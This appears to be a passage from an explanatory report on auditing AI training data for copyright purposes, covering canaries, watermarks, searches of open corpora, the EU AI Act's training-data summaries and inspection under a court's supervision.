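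This argument concerns proof with a known error rate. It does not undermine the Pile experiments, because the researchers knew which texts the model had trained on and had comparable texts it had not trained on. A low loss can still be a reason to investigate further. Majhi and Bagchi accept the same limit for their swap test on Stable Diffusion, where there is no random split and they have to assume that the two sets are comparable.

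### Random marks added before publication

A rights holder can do the randomising instead of the developer, but must do it before publishing the work. Zhang and colleagues describe a test based on canaries, which are random strings planted in data to see whether a model learns them. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to each article, or hide a string in the page's code. Later, the auditor computes the model's loss on the chosen string and on the alternatives the newspaper could have drawn, and ranks the losses from lowest to highest.

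If the chosen string had no influence on the model, the ranking would be the same whichever string the newspaper had drawn from the list. At most k of the N strings can rank in the top k, so the probability that the chosen one is among them is at most k/N. With 1,000 possible strings, a place in the top 10 gives a p-value of 0.01. Nobody has to retrain the model or know what else is in the corpus.

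In another design, which Majhi and Bagchi mention in their review, the owner of a work makes two marked copies and publishes one at random. A photographer could make two versions of each of 200 pictures, with slightly different invisible marks, and toss a coin to decide which to put online. The photographer has to toss separately for each picture and keep the other versions private. If the model never trained on the published versions, it should favour them in about half of the pairs. If it favours them in 120 of 200, the p-value is about 0.003.

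Owners can also watermark text by using a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and favouring the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will favour them too. In an example that Zhang and colleagues cite, a passage contained 28 green words when about 9 would be expected, which has a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ by chance. They report that the method can detect training use when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. One author's works would make up a far smaller share of a general web corpus.

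All of these designs need reliable records, because someone who could choose the "random" string after seeing the model's losses could make any developer look guilty. The owner should therefore deposit the list and the draw with a third party before publication. If the developer's data cleaning removes the marks, the test loses power but doesn't produce false accusations. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes canaries that readers don't notice, with a controlled false alarm rate so that the result can serve as evidence in court.

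Ordinary embeddings are poorly suited to detecting marks. CLIP would give the photographer's two versions nearly the same vector, so an MMD or swap test on CLIP embeddings would have almost no power. The auditor needs either the model's loss or an encoder that is sensitive to the mark.

A positive result proves that the marked version influenced the model. It doesn't prove that any output reproduces the work, or that the developer took the marked version from the owner's website, since someone else may have reposted it with the mark intact.

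An exception is when the canary itself appears in an output. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to privacy in synthetic data, suggests searching for full or partial matches when an auditor has only a model's outputs. If a million outputs each contained one random nine-digit number, the chance that any of them matched a particular canary would be about one in 1,000. A match is therefore good evidence that the model reproduced the canary, though it may not have copied the article around it.

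### Searching open corpora

None of these designs helps with works that are already online without marks. For those, the auditor needs at least partial access to the corpus.

Some developers publish their training corpora. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo language models, and its OLMoTrace tool, released in 2025, finds passages in a model's output that appear word for word in the training text. The tool can identify exact copies from a particular work, but finding altered copies requires a similarity search. An auditor can also compare the distribution of the model's outputs with a random sample from an open corpus, instead of using a proxy.

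To answer the held-out question, the auditor also needs comparable works that the developer left out of the training data. The Pile has them, but Das and colleagues note that several other open collections, including RedPajama, Dolma and LAION, have no designated test set. They also describe a trend towards secrecy, even among developers who let anyone download their models.

An auditor could get closer than Mukherjee and Chang did to the training data of the two oldest models in their study, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. Developers trained both models largely on LAION's public lists of links to captioned web images. LAION withdrew its largest list in 2023 after researchers found links to child abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version in 2024. An auditor could sample paintings from that version and measure how far AI-ArtBench is from them. Dead links and removed entries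 would make the sample imperfect, but the auditor could estimate the proxy gap instead of guessing it.

### The EU's public summaries

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026.

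Under the Commission's template, developers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content. Most have to list the top 10% of domains, but smaller companies can list fewer. Developers don't have to list individual works.

An auditor can't answer any of the three questions from such a summary alone, but she can use it to choose a better proxy by sampling works from the listed sites. She still can't calculate the proxy gap, because she won't know which pages the developer kept after filtering or how often it repeated them in training. A publisher that finds its domain on the list has evidence that the developer scraped the site, but not that it trained on a particular article.

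### Inspection under a court's supervision

Litigation can give an auditor much better access. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors examine its training data on a secured computer without internet access. News publishers suing the company searched its data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024, some of the publishers' search results were lost, and each side blamed the other.

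In this kind of inspection, a lawyer can answer the single-work question by looking up the original of a suspicious output. If the court also allows random sampling, an expert can answer the distribution question. She can answer the held-out question only if the developer set aside comparable works, ideally at random, and hands those over too. Outsiders usually can't check the results, because protective orders keep the data confidential.

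*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) argues that comparisons with a corpus disclosed by the accused developer are weak evidence. The developer could leave out relevant works or hand over a processed version that nobody can verify. It could also add many unrelated documents or near-duplicates, which would change each output's nearest neighbours and make a fixed similarity threshold unreliable. Without the true corpus, a judge cannot decide how much similarity is meaningful.

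These objections are strongest when the search finds nothing. If the disclosed corpus contains the original of a long copied passage, adding other documents doesn't remove it. A court, unlike an outside researcher, can also order a developer to explain how it assembled the data and punish it for withholding files.

An expert can partly check the disclosed corpus for omissions by collecting long passages that the model recites word for word and looking for each one in the corpus. If a distinctive passage is missing, the developer should explain why. If she picks 300 such passages at random and finds them all, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passages this method can elicit are missing. The check can't detect the omission of works that the model learned from but can't recite.
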